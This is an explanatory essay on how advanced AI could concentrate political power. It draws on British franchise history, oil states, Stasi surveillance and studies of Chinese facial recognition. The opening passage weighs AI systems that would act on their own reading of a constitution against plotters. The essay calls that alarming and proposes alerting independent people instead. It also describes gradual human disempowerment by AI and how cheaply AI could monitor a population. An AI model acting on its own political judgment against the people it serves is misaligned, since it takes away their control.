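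Refusal alone does not solve the problem of the 90% that do nothing, because machines that only refuse would leave any small force that obeys the plotter unopposed. But machines that fight on their own reading of the constitution would be alarming. Davidson and colleagues suggest a middle course in which AI systems alert several independent people whenever someone asks for help with a coup. In Singh's terms, this could be very powerful, because a plotter needs every officer to believe that the others have already joined. A prompt message to the legislature, the courts and the rest of the high command would make that much harder to believe.

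## Votes in Britain, oil states and what rulers need from citizens

Soldiers can stop a coup overnight by stalling, while ordinary citizens influence their rulers more slowly, because rulers have needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. Several writers on AI think this need is a large part of why democracies exist, and that rulers would stop sharing power if machines met that need instead. They draw on research into why British elites let more people vote between 1832 and 1918, and into countries where oil pays for the government.

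### Britain, 1832 to 1918

The Great Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6% (Aidt and Franck, 2015, *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*). These percentages are small partly because women and people under 21, who made up about 75% of the population, could not vote at any time in the nineteenth century (Spychal, 2026, *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?*). Among adult men, the share who could vote rose from about one in ten to about one in five.

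The Reform Act of 1867 raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million and gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency. The act of 1884 raised it from three million to five million, according to The Victorian Web, and gave most farm labourers the vote. About 40% of men still could not vote in the 1885 election, according to LSE's *History of General Elections*. In 1918 Parliament dropped the property qualification for men and gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property qualification.

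### A promise nobody believes

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites gave poor people the vote to prevent revolution, even though poor voters could then tax the rich. A frightened elite could promise money instead, but workers wouldn't trust it to keep paying. A revolt needs hunger or unemployment and a rare moment when people can organise, and once that moment is over the elite can stop paying. Giving workers the vote makes the promise believable, because they will then help to set taxes in quiet years too.

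The condition is that elites give votes when the threat of revolt is rare, and money when it is frequent. Suppose a worker earns 10 a year. Taxes can bring him at most another 4, because beyond that the rich would move their wealth out of the tax collector's reach. A revolution would destroy a lot but leave him with 12 a year for good. He values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, which makes a steady income worth ten times its yearly amount. Let q be the chance, in any year, that workers are able to revolt. His options are worth:

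- revolution: 12 × 10 = 120
- the vote, with the full transfer every year: 14 × 10 = 140
- money without the vote: 14 now, then 14 in years when workers can revolt and 10 in years when they can't, or 14 + 9 × (10 + 4q) = 104 + 36q

Money is enough to prevent a revolution only if 104 + 36q is at least 120, where q is the share of years in which workers can revolt. That requires q to be at least 44%. If workers can revolt in one year out of four, the promise of money is worth only 113, so the elite has to give them the vote. Awkwardly, this implies that well-organised workers are less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Bismarck built a welfare state but kept parliament weak in Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe.

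In the example, with q at 25%, a worker certain of getting the vote in the next crisis would value waiting at about 132, so he would accept money this time. But the elite could then put off reform in every crisis, so he would have no reason to be certain. The logic therefore supports brinkmanship as much as prompt surrender. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later published a correction to the paper.

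They also assume that nobody can take the vote back, reasoning that excluding people becomes difficult once parties have formed. But their own paper includes a counterexample in France, which gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848 and took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850.

### What the Swing riots did

When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced the reform bill in 1831, he said, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Acemoglu and Robinson quote this as evidence for their theory. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misread Grey and made other errors with the evidence.

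Aidt and Franck looked for better evidence in the Swing riots, in which English farm labourers smashed threshing machines and burned hayricks. The riots peaked between the general elections of summer 1830 and spring 1831, the second of which was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. For each extra riot, the share of seats going to the Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform, was 0.47 percentage points higher. That is enough to explain about half of the rise in their average share, from 42.9% to 56.6%. Riots 50 to 75 km away made no measurable difference, and places that later had riots had not voted differently in 1830.

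Riots might still have broken out in places that were turning towards reform for other reasons. So Aidt and Franck also used a natural experiment, which uses an accident of history or geography in place of random assignment. The riots started at Sevenoaks in Kent and spread along the main roads, so a constituency's travel time from Sevenoaks affected how many riots it had. Travel time should have affected the vote only through the riots. This method and another that matched similar constituencies gave effects two to five times as large.

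Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, re-examined the data and found that the larger estimates came from ignoring how the effect varied between places. He rejects the claims that the riots were instrumental in passing the act and that fear of revolution influenced voters. The smaller estimates are probably a better guide. They suggest that riots helped the reformers, but they don't show that reform would have failed without the riots.

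A bigger problem with using 1832 to support the theory is that the rioters didn't get the vote. Farm labourers had to wait until 1884. In Acemoglu and Robinson's own model, a reform that leaves the poor in a minority doesn't make the elite's promises believable. The act looks more like an attempt to win over the middle class before it joined the labourers. The elite also may not have had the choice that the model gives it. According to the University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy*, states had no means of collecting redistributive taxes before they widened the vote.

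The theory fits the evidence better across many countries. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied Europe from 1820 to 1938. They used revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure how frightened elites were, and found that greater fear was associated with wider voting rights.

### Parties looking for voters

The main rival theory is that politicians widened the vote to win elections. In 1866 the Conservatives, led in the House of Commons by Benjamin Disraeli, helped to defeat a Liberal bill that would have let more men vote. A year later, as a minister in Lord Derby's minority government, Disraeli steered a more radical bill through the Commons. According to this theory, he expected the new voters to be grateful.

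Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the act increased the electorate by 145% in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, and by only 45% in the counties, where they were strong. They also point out that the Conservatives lost the next election, but admit that this is weak evidence because politicians can miscalculate. They think that both parties saw reform as inevitable, especially after riots in Hyde Park in July 1866, and that each wanted to set the terms. If so, reform happened because of unrest, though competition between the parties shaped much of its content.

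For women's suffrage, the evidence favours party competition as the explanation. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, concluded from worldwide data that elites extended the vote to poorer classes in response to revolutionary threats, but to women for electoral reasons. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, found that in 44% of the countries that enfranchised women, women gained the vote gradually, after some men already had it. In those countries, politicians supported reform if they faced real competition and thought women would vote for their party.

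Even if people lost their jobs to AI, political parties would still need their votes to win, as long as elections stayed competitive.

### Railways, soldiers and votes

Britain dropped the property test for male voters in 1918, toward the end of the first war in which it had conscripted men. Many scholars think rulers traded votes for military service.

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) argue in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* that rulers came to need so many soldiers because of railways. Earlier armies mostly fed themselves from the land they marched through, and an army of millions would have starved. With trains, a state could put 10% of its population in the field. In data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000, each extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime. The trend then reversed. Countries that had acquired cruise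 missiles mobilised at least one percentage point less of their population, but nuclear and other long-range weapons arrived in the same period, so Onorato and colleagues don't attribute the drop to cruise missiles alone.

Their study explains the size of armies but doesn't test whether soldiers got the vote. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested that in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, using countries where some men still lacked the vote. The chance that a country gave more men the vote in a given year was about 1.5% without conscription, 2.3% with conscription in peacetime and 11.9% with conscription in wartime. These figures are rough because the data include only 47 extensions of the vote.

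Ingesson and colleagues think this was a bargain rather than a response to fear. If rulers had feared armed men, reform would have come when the soldiers returned home and the danger was greatest, and rulers would have made other democratic reforms too. The researchers found neither pattern. Vesperoni, in *Democracy and International Conflict*, suggests another military motive. An elite that wants to win wars may gain by letting poorer voters decide how much to spend on weapons, because those voters pay less of the tax bill.

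The cases don't always fit one theory neatly. Ingesson and colleagues cite the German Empire, which gave all men over 25 the vote in 1871, as a state that gave soldiers the vote in return for their service. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the same empire as a case where the elite kept power because parliament could not appoint ministers.

The period after mass armies ended is at least as relevant to AI. Britain's last conscripts left the forces in 1963 and the United States ended its draft in 1973. Neither country took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers, though both governments still needed those men's taxes and work.

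### When oil pays for the government

Oil revenue allows a ruler to do without most taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross described several ways this could weaken accountability. People who pay little tax may demand less say in how the government spends money. The ruler can buy support with jobs and subsidies, and pay for a larger police force and army. Oil wealth also tends to come without the factories and offices where workers elsewhere learned skills and organised.

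Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even outside the Middle East. Other minerals had a similar effect. In *The Oil Curse* (2012) he reported that oil states were 50% more likely than other states to have autocratic rulers. Scholars call this pattern the resource curse.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this claim in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark reveals little about oil's effect on democracy, because the two countries differed in many ways before either produced oil. They instead followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its resource income rose. They found that it didn't, and that if anything, higher resource income was associated with slightly more democracy.

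Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long series mixed two different periods. Until the 1970s foreign companies owned most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalised the industry, just as prices soared. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect to change at that point, they found in the same data that oil income hindered transitions to democracy in the later period.

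This reply is convincing because it follows from the theory, which is about money that reaches the ruler, not oil in the ground. But it leaves only a few decades of evidence, mostly that oil helps dictatorships last longer. There is much less evidence that oil destroys established democracies. Applying Acemoglu and Robinson's logic in reverse, Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can even help democracy in very unequal countries, since rich people have less to fear from poor voters when oil pays for social spending.

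Norway is the usual example of a country that stayed democratic after finding oil. It had a constitution from 1814, governments answerable to parliament from 1884, votes for all men from 1898 and for women from 1913. When oil companies made the first big discovery in its waters in 1969, parties, newspapers and courts could already watch what the government did with the money. Parliament taxed the oil companies heavily, set up a national fund in 1990, and since 2001 has followed a rule that the government should spend only about the fund's expected real return. Norwegians also kept paying high taxes on income and purchases, and most of the state's revenue still came from sources other than oil. Norway therefore shows that strong institutions can survive a windfall, but not what would happen if the state stopped needing taxpayers.

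### Three arguments about AI

Ben Garfinkel's essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) notes that for most of the history of states, nearly all were autocracies, and that countries where most adults can vote have appeared only in the last two centuries. Garfinkel argues that democracy may have spread because industrialisation made ordinary people more valuable and harder to suppress. If machines could do their work, strikes would lose their force. If machines could also do the work of police and soldiers, revolts would too, and democracy might become rare again.

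In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that once AI produces most income, governments and companies will have little reason to invest in people, just as the ruler of an oil state has little reason to build schools. They expect companies to start by hiring fewer beginners, then automate jobs further up the hierarchy.

In both arguments, some people remain in charge. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think that even these people could lose control. They write that people keep economies, cultures and states working in their interest partly through open choices, such as voting and deciding what to buy, and partly because these systems need them to function. They think the second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would, they write, "have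 little incentive to ensure citizens' representation".

This can happen without anyone plotting it. Companies that hand decisions to AI take business from those that keep people in charge, grow richer and lobby for laws that suit them. Meanwhile, young people stop learning skills that machines may soon have. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but lose their say, and in the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, also warn that AI may concentrate wealth and power and leave only the façade of democracy.

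### How good is the comparison with oil?

Advanced AI could reduce rulers' dependence on citizens more than oil has, because oil never replaced soldiers, or even oil workers. In late 1978 Iran's oil workers went on strike against the Shah and stopped most of the country's exports. He left the country in January 1979, and in February the army declared itself neutral. The Shah had needed both groups despite his oil income, but he might not have needed them if he had had capable enough machines.

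The Gulf monarchies may be a better guide to Kulveit and colleagues' milder version. They import much of their labour, and their citizens live well on oil money without much power. Kuwait's elected parliament gave its citizens more say than most in the Gulf, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

In other respects the comparison is too gloomy. Oil rulers mostly had the money before their people had the vote, whereas people in today's democracies can already vote and could use their votes to tax AI and share the proceeds. Whether people's work is needed is also a poor guide to whether they keep their political rights. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments spend heavily on them. Between 1890 and 1908, the American South took the vote away from most Black men even though its farms depended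 on their labour.

These examples disprove the simple version of the argument, that people have rights while they are useful and lose them when they aren't. They don't show that rights would survive if hardly anyone were useful. Retired people have children who work and pay taxes, and they live among workers who expect to retire themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson think votes are hard to take back because parties have organised and would resist. Without strikes, taxes or soldiers who might refuse orders, that resistance would have to come from courts and elections alone.

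Who receives the AI income also matters. When foreign companies took most of the oil profits, Andersen and Ross found no clear effect on democracy. AI in 2026 looks more like that earlier period, since the profits go to private companies and governments must tax them to get a share. Such a government still needs its other taxpayers, but it also has to bargain with a few very rich firms that may be able to move their profits abroad.

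Governments still depend heavily on workers. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US output stayed at around 60% for over a century. In December 2026 the International Business Times reported a narrower measure, employees' pay and benefits, which came to 49.6% of gross domestic income (the total income earned from producing the country's output) in the third quarter. That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Even so, with about half of that income going to employees, the US is far from being an oil state. In the 2024 fiscal year about 84% of federal revenue came from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, and about 11% from the corporate income tax.

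### Taxes and ownership

If pay keeps falling as a share of income, governments will have to tax AI profits to pay for pensions and support people who lose their jobs. But those taxes would make governments resemble oil states, which could make them less accountable to their citizens.

Economists have proposed a partial solution for oil states: pay the oil revenue to citizens in equal shares, then tax some of it back. Todd Moss called this "oil to cash". People who see money leave their accounts are more likely to ask where it went, and the government has to keep records of everyone and justify its tax rates. The same could be done with AI revenue. But a ruler who controls the payments doesn't really depend on the taxes, because he could keep the money instead of paying it out.

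Broad ownership of AI companies would give people an income that doesn't pass through the government's budget. Russia tried something like this in 1992, when it gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people were short of money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few businessmen ended up owning the best firms. A similar plan for AI companies would probably have to bar people from selling their shares. It would also need courts willing to defend small shareholders against the government and the companies.

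Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed another kind of promise in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), in which AI companies would commit in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits. Committing early is sensible because it is easier to promise profits before having them. But Acemoglu and Robinson's question still applies of who could make a company keep its promise once it was rich enough to ignore everyone else.

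Drago and Laine would rather keep people needed. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and to make it widely available. That would preserve the old bargain between rulers and citizens, but the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe works against it, and a company might fail if it followed this advice and its competitors did not. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

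Norway's history and the franchise model both suggest acting early, while workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes. They also suggest relying more on voting rights and independent institutions than on payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled the cut legal. Alaskans could still vote on the issue, and in 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised to restore the full dividend, though they have not received it in most years since.

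## East Germany's secret police and the limits of human surveillance

Rulers who no longer need their citizens' taxes still have to find out who is plotting against them, and that has always taken a lot of people. East Germany used more people for this, relative to its population, than any other state in history. Its Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, opened letters, tapped telephones and ran informers in offices, churches and families for almost forty years. Yet the government collapsed within a few weeks in the autumn of 1989.

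### Officers, informers and files

By 1989 the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees. According to the historian Gary Bruce in Spiekermann's collection *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (2014), the Gestapo had about 7,000 before the war to police a population more than three times as large.

An informer usually signed a pledge of secrecy, took a cover name and met an officer every few weeks or months, often in a flat lent by another collaborator. The informer described what colleagues or neighbours said, whom they met and whether they hoped to leave for the West. The officer wrote this up for the informer's file and for the files of the people mentioned. Clerks found the files through two card indexes. One matched real names to registration numbers and the other matched those numbers to cases, so nobody could identify an informer from one index alone. Analysts in Berlin condensed the reports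 for the minister, Erich Mielke, and for the leaders of the ruling communist party, the SED.

In the district of Perleberg, which Bruce studied, 53 Stasi employees covered about 90,000 people. Twenty-four of them worked directly on surveillance (Bruce also gives 18), and most of the others were clerks or guards. The staff ran about 600 informers, met them between 2,100 and 2,800 times a year in the mid to late 1980s, and collected over 5,000 reports in most years.

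Much of this was poor. Officers earned promotions and bonuses by recruiting informers and meeting them often. About half of all informers belonged to the SED, compared with only one in five adults, and people were careful about what they said to known party members. Other informers reported under threat. When one teacher asked to stop because his Christian faith forbade spying, the officer asked whether he liked his job. At least 40% of Perleberg's monitoring operations began with opened mail or tips from people who were not registered informers, such as headteachers and factory managers.

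Historians disagree about how many informers there were, largely because they disagree about who counts as one. Bruce uses 173,000 for 1989. In 2008 Helmut Müller-Enbergs raised the estimate to 189,000 (DW, *Citizen Spies*, 2008), which the Stasi Records Archive (BStU) also uses. But about 63,000 of the informers Bruce counts only lent out their homes or reported on the public mood in general terms. Leaving them out gives about 110,000, close to the figure that the historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk proposed in 2013. Counting the headteachers and managers would push the total up again.

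### Breaking up groups without arrests

In the 1950s the Stasi relied on mass arrests and long prison sentences. By the 1970s the SED leader, Erich Honecker, wanted recognition and loans from the West, and political trials had become embarrassing. The Stasi turned to a method it called decomposition (*Zersetzung*), which a 1976 directive set out in detail. Officers were to ruin a target's reputation, arrange failures at work and spread mistrust inside opposition groups.

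Stasi officers first studied each person's weak points. Then they might send anonymous letters, start a rumour that a group's most active member was an informer, or get someone passed over for a job. Their plans for the dissidents Ulrike and Gerd Poppe, a married couple, included encouraging Ulrike to leave Gerd. The victims often couldn't prove that anyone was behind their bad luck, and there was no trial for Western newspapers to report.

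Decomposition took a lot of work because each plan had to fit one person's life and someone had to carry it out. The historian Konrad Jarausch argues in Spiekermann's collection that moving away from physical violence also gave potential victims more freedom to act. Some people gave up on careers and foreign travel, which left the Stasi with less to threaten them with.

### How many people could the Stasi watch?

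East Germany had about 16 million people, or 176 for every full-time Stasi employee. It had one informer for every 85 people if informers numbered 189,000, or one for about every 145 if they numbered 110,000.

These ratios make the surveillance look more complete than it was. Even in Perleberg, 5,000 reports a year came to one for every 18 inhabitants. If 45% of all Stasi staff worked directly on surveillance, as in Perleberg, that would be about 41,000 officers. If each could handle five cases at a time, they could closely watch 206,000 people, or 1.3% of the population. If each case needed two officers, they could watch about 21,000, or 0.13%. Both figures are probably too high, because many employees in Berlin spied abroad, checked passports or guarded buildings.

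The historian Jens Gieseke reaches a similar conclusion from the files and calls the idea of "total penetration" misleading. The Stasi concentrated on people trying to leave the country, on the economy and on the loyalty of officials. Workers could grumble about prices and tell political jokes without much risk, as long as they didn't act together. Fear still restrained people when the Stasi wasn't listening, because nobody knew which conversations it would hear about.

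### The same sum with AI

Suppose a government today wanted software to read every message and listen to every call in a country of 16 million. The estimate below assumes that:

- each person sends, receives or speaks 5,000 words a day, made up of 500 words of messages and half an hour of calls at 150 words a minute
- one word takes 1.5 tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge
- a small model reads everything for $0.10 per million tokens and writes a 100-token note on each person every day for $0.40 per million, which was Google's list price for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 2025
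- turning speech into text costs $0.04 an hour, a 2025 list price from the company Groq
- telephone and messaging companies hand over everything in readable form

The model would read 120 billion tokens a day, or about 44 trillion a year. Reading them and writing the notes would cost $4.6 million, and transcribing 2.9 billion hours of calls would cost another $117 million. A stronger model at $3 and $15 per million tokens would raise the total from about $121 million to $257 million. For comparison, the table's assumed cost of a Stasi employee today is $50,000 a year.

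| | People covered | Cost per year | Cost per person covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stasi staff, two officers per case | 21,000 | $4.6 billion | about $220,000 |
| Stasi staff, five cases per officer | 206,000 | $4.6 billion | about $22,000 |
| AI, small model | 16 million | $121 million | about $8 |
| AI, stronger model | 16 million | $257 million | about $16 |

The comparison is rough. The Stasi's budget also paid for prisons and foreign espionage, while the AI estimate leaves out storage, engineers and the cost of getting the data. The price of computing for a given level of AI ability has fallen since 2025, so the AI figures are too high. Even if they were ten times too low, the government could monitor everyone for less than the Stasi spent on wages.

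The last assumption is the weakest, because many messaging services now encrypt messages so that even the company can't read them. A government would have to ban such encryption or break into people's phones. It would also miss conversations in kitchens, which informers could hear. But it could use location records, purchases and browsing history, which the Stasi never had. David Bader, a professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told The Hill (*Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, 2026) that profiling millions of Americans from such data "used to be computationally impractical".

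People still have to act on the software's results. Suppose 10,000 people are organising opposition, and the software correctly flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 169,000 people, of whom only 5% were organisers. A court should reject such evidence. A secret police force with 41,000 officers would have about four cases per officer, which is within the more generous estimate above. So this many mistakes would restrain a government only if it cared about accusing innocent people.

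AI could also do some of the work of decomposition, such as studying a person's weaknesses and forging letters from friends. That would remove another limit, since this work took so much effort that the Stasi could do it to only a small number of people.

### What spying did to trust and income

Being watched may harm people even if nobody arrests them. Comparing heavily and lightly spied-on places doesn't prove this, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) avoids this problem with a natural experiment, comparing neighbouring counties on either side of a regional boundary. These counties were often alike but answered to different regional Stasi offices, some of which recruited more informers than others. The paper uses a statistical method to isolate differences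 that came from how the Stasi was organised and not from local conditions.

After reunification, people in the more heavily spied-on counties trusted one another and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. An earlier version of the study, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), also found fewer patents per person and greater population loss in these counties. A plausible explanation is that people who expect betrayal are less willing to start businesses with strangers or lend them money.

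The design can't rule out other effects of the regional boundaries, which also separated party leaderships that may have treated their areas differently. Every county had some spying, so the study compares more spying with less. Some of the loss of trust may date from after 1991, when a new law let people read their files and find out who had informed on them.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to AI. Informers were friends, colleagues and sometimes spouses, so discovering one gave people good reason to trust others less. Software that reads messages doesn't require a friend to betray anyone. It might do less damage to trust between people and more to trust in institutions, but this study can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of being betrayed by someone close.

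### A regime that had been warned

The Stasi knew in 1989 that the country was in trouble. Siegfried Gehlert, its chief in Karl-Marx-Stadt (now Chemnitz), had passed on 120 memoranda since 1987 about shortages, pollution and the restricted press. The historian Jefferson Adams writes in Spiekermann's collection that neither the party nor the bureaucracy heeded them. On 31 August 1989, Mielke asked one of his generals whether "17 June" was going to break out the next day, according to the Stasi Mediathek's *Dienstbesprechung zwischen Mielke und den Chefs der Bezirksverwaltungen*. He meant the 1953 uprising, which Soviet tanks had put down.

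Better information wouldn't have solved the SED's main problem, which was that people wanted to travel, vote in real elections and live as well as West Germans. The party couldn't allow free travel or real elections without risking its rule, and it couldn't afford West German living standards. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in the summer of 1989, East Germans began leaving through it in large numbers, and the Stasi, though it could count them, had no way to make them want to stay.

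### Hidden preferences

Almost nobody predicted how fast the East German government would fall. Earlier that year, the economist Timur Kuran had published an explanation for such surprises in *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989). He argues that people who dislike their government hide their views while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. Everyone then underestimates how many others feel the same, and a small event can set off a revolt that looked impossible.

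For example, suppose ten people will each protest once a certain number of others are protesting, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first person protests alone and the second joins him, but the protest stops growing there because everyone else needs at least three others. Now suppose the third person sees the police stand aside one evening, and his threshold drops from 3 to 2. He joins, which makes three protesters and brings in the fourth person. The rest follow one by one, so a slight change in one person's willingness to protest increases the turnout from two to ten.

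A secret police force would find this hard to foresee, because the third person may not know his own threshold until the moment comes. Kuran also told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that hiding one's views is a burden. This helps explain why people stop hiding them so readily once they feel safe.

The Stasi's own files suggest that the theory needs revising. Its reports from the 1970s show that people often complained about the travel ban and the lack of free elections, so their discontent was hardly a secret. But nobody knew how many of them would march, or under what conditions.

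Susanne Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. She argues that turnout gave the public information about how bad the regime was. A march by a few well-known dissidents reveals little, because everyone expects them to protest. A much larger crowd than expected, full of ordinary people, suggests that discontent is widespread. Once everyone had learned this, the marches revealed less and slowly died out. East Germans already knew about the Wall, though, so they probably learned more from the marches about one another and about what the police would do.

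### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

The marches grew out of Monday prayers for peace at St Nicholas Church. About 1,200 people gathered there on 4 September, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. Courts sentenced many activists to several months in prison, which set off protests across the country in their support. On 25 September about 5,000 people marched and the surprised police let them, according to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989*.

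The government was prepared to use force. In his *Secret Instructions* of June 1989, Mielke approved of China's "resolute measures" against the protesters in Beijing. On 7 October, security forces used truncheons and water cannon against marches of about 1,500 people in Karl-Marx-Stadt and 3,000 in Plauen. The authorities openly threatened to use firearms in Leipzig on Monday 9 October, and had 8,000 men ready.

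That afternoon the conductor Kurt Masur invited three local party officials to his home, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. They wrote an appeal for calm and dialogue, which was broadcast on the radio and read in the churches. About 70,000 people then came to march. The police chief suggested a retreat, and local officials could not reach Honecker in Berlin. The police were ordered to act only to protect themselves. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting regional party leader, told them to take no action unless the marchers attacked, according to Chronik der Mauer. He had telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, to ask whether to break up the march at the railway station as planned. By the time Krenz called back, the marchers had passed the station.

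Krenz's supporters later credited him with the decision not to use force, but others disputed this. The timing suggests that the officials in Leipzig made the decision, partly because nobody above them would. The size of the crowd also mattered. The same government had used force against 3,000 people two days earlier, but the interior ministry's chief of staff concluded that his men could not push 70,000 off the ring road.

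More than 300,000 Soviet troops were stationed in East Germany and could have changed the outcome, but Mikhail Gorbachev kept them in their barracks. Krenz replaced Honecker on 18 October and went to Moscow two weeks later. IBTimes UK's *Berlin Wall* reports that he asked Gorbachev for more money and military support, and Gorbachev was dismissive. The Wall opened on 9 November. In December and January crowds occupied the Stasi's offices, and its officers mostly let them in. The historian Walter Süß writes in Spiekermann's collection that the Stasi's generals had stopped believing repression alone could end the crisis and waited for the party to offer something better.

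### What cheaper surveillance would change

AI would have removed the limit on how much the Stasi's officers had time to do, and much of the Stasi's need for informers. It would not have given Honecker a policy that people wanted, persuaded Hackenberg to order an attack, or brought Soviet tanks out of their barracks. Those limits depended on a few people and on a foreign government that had its own reasons to stay out.

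But cheap surveillance could reduce the amount of force a government needs. If software detected a protest when it involved only two people, the police might be able to stop it before it reached ten. Leipzig is some evidence against this, because the Stasi knew who the organisers were, and jailing them in September only brought more people out. A better-informed government, though, might have known which arrests would cause an outcry. A government that read everyone's messages might also learn less over time, as people became more careful about what they wrote, but people too frightened to write to each other would find it hard to organise.

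The greatest danger would come from combining AI surveillance with robotic police or soldiers that obey one person. Hackenberg's hesitation mattered because Berlin needed him to pass on the order. It therefore seems sensible to keep the agencies that watch people separate from those that can arrest them. The Stasi did both, and had its own prisons and an armed regiment.

Laws could also replace some of the limits that labour costs used to set. In the United States a judge has to approve each criminal wiretap, and the courts publish the number every year, usually a few thousand. A similar rule for AI analysis would limit how many people could be closely watched, because judges have time for only so many cases. The rule would have to cover data that governments buy as well as data they intercept. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of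 the AI company Anthropic, noted that American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant.

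## China's facial recognition and what AI surveillance has done

China's police have bought facial recognition on a large scale since the early 2010s, and the finance ministry keeps a database of the contracts. Researchers have used these records to measure whether surveillance technology reduces unrest, which nobody could do for the Stasi. The best studies cover years before 2022, and the software in that period mostly recognised faces and matched records. Censors and police later began using language models, which can read and summarise what people write, but there is much less evidence about them.

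### Police buy after unrest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues went through almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The researchers measured unrest with a database that software had compiled from news reports, which listed 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then compared contracts and unrest in each prefecture (the level of government below the province), quarter by quarter.

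Chinese police bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest. Roughly 18 more recorded events of unrest (one standard deviation) were followed by about 0.7 more contracts (about 0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

A booming city might have more labour disputes and more money for equipment, so this pattern doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but shouldn't otherwise affect what the police buy. They used an algorithm to select the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, their combinations, and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The top predictor was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere. When they counted only the unrest that these conditions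 predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

The larger figure is uncertain. The method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24. Weather alone predicted unrest poorly, so the result depends on combining weather with unrest elsewhere. But other versions of the calculation gave estimates between about 0.2 and 0.4. It seems safe to say that unrest leads police to buy facial recognition, but the size of the effect is unclear.

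### Did facial recognition reduce unrest?

Police buy the most facial recognition where there is the most unrest, so simply comparing prefectures with more and less of it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead used weather that favors protest, and found that the same weather produced less unrest where police had already bought more AI. Where police had an average stock of AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the same rise increased unrest by only 0.69, a quarter less. When they measured AI and cameras together, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and state banks.

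I would put more weight on the direction of this result than on its size.

The basic estimate is only just distinguishable from chance, although it gets stronger after adjusting for population. While the weather is random, police forces did not buy AI at random, so those that bought more may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked several possible differences, including past unrest, police hiring and local officials' hopes of promotion, and none explained the result. The unrest figures also come from news reports, so part of the fall could reflect less reporting. They think this unlikely because Chinese censors have mostly allowed news of local unrest.

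In average weather, a larger stock of AI made almost no difference to unrest, so the technology seems to have kept bad quarters from getting worse without making places calmer in general. The study measures local events, so it can't show whether AI would stop a nationwide uprising.

A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the first direct evidence that AI reduces the number of people a ruler needs for policing. Officers still have to make arrests, though, so they can still refuse orders.

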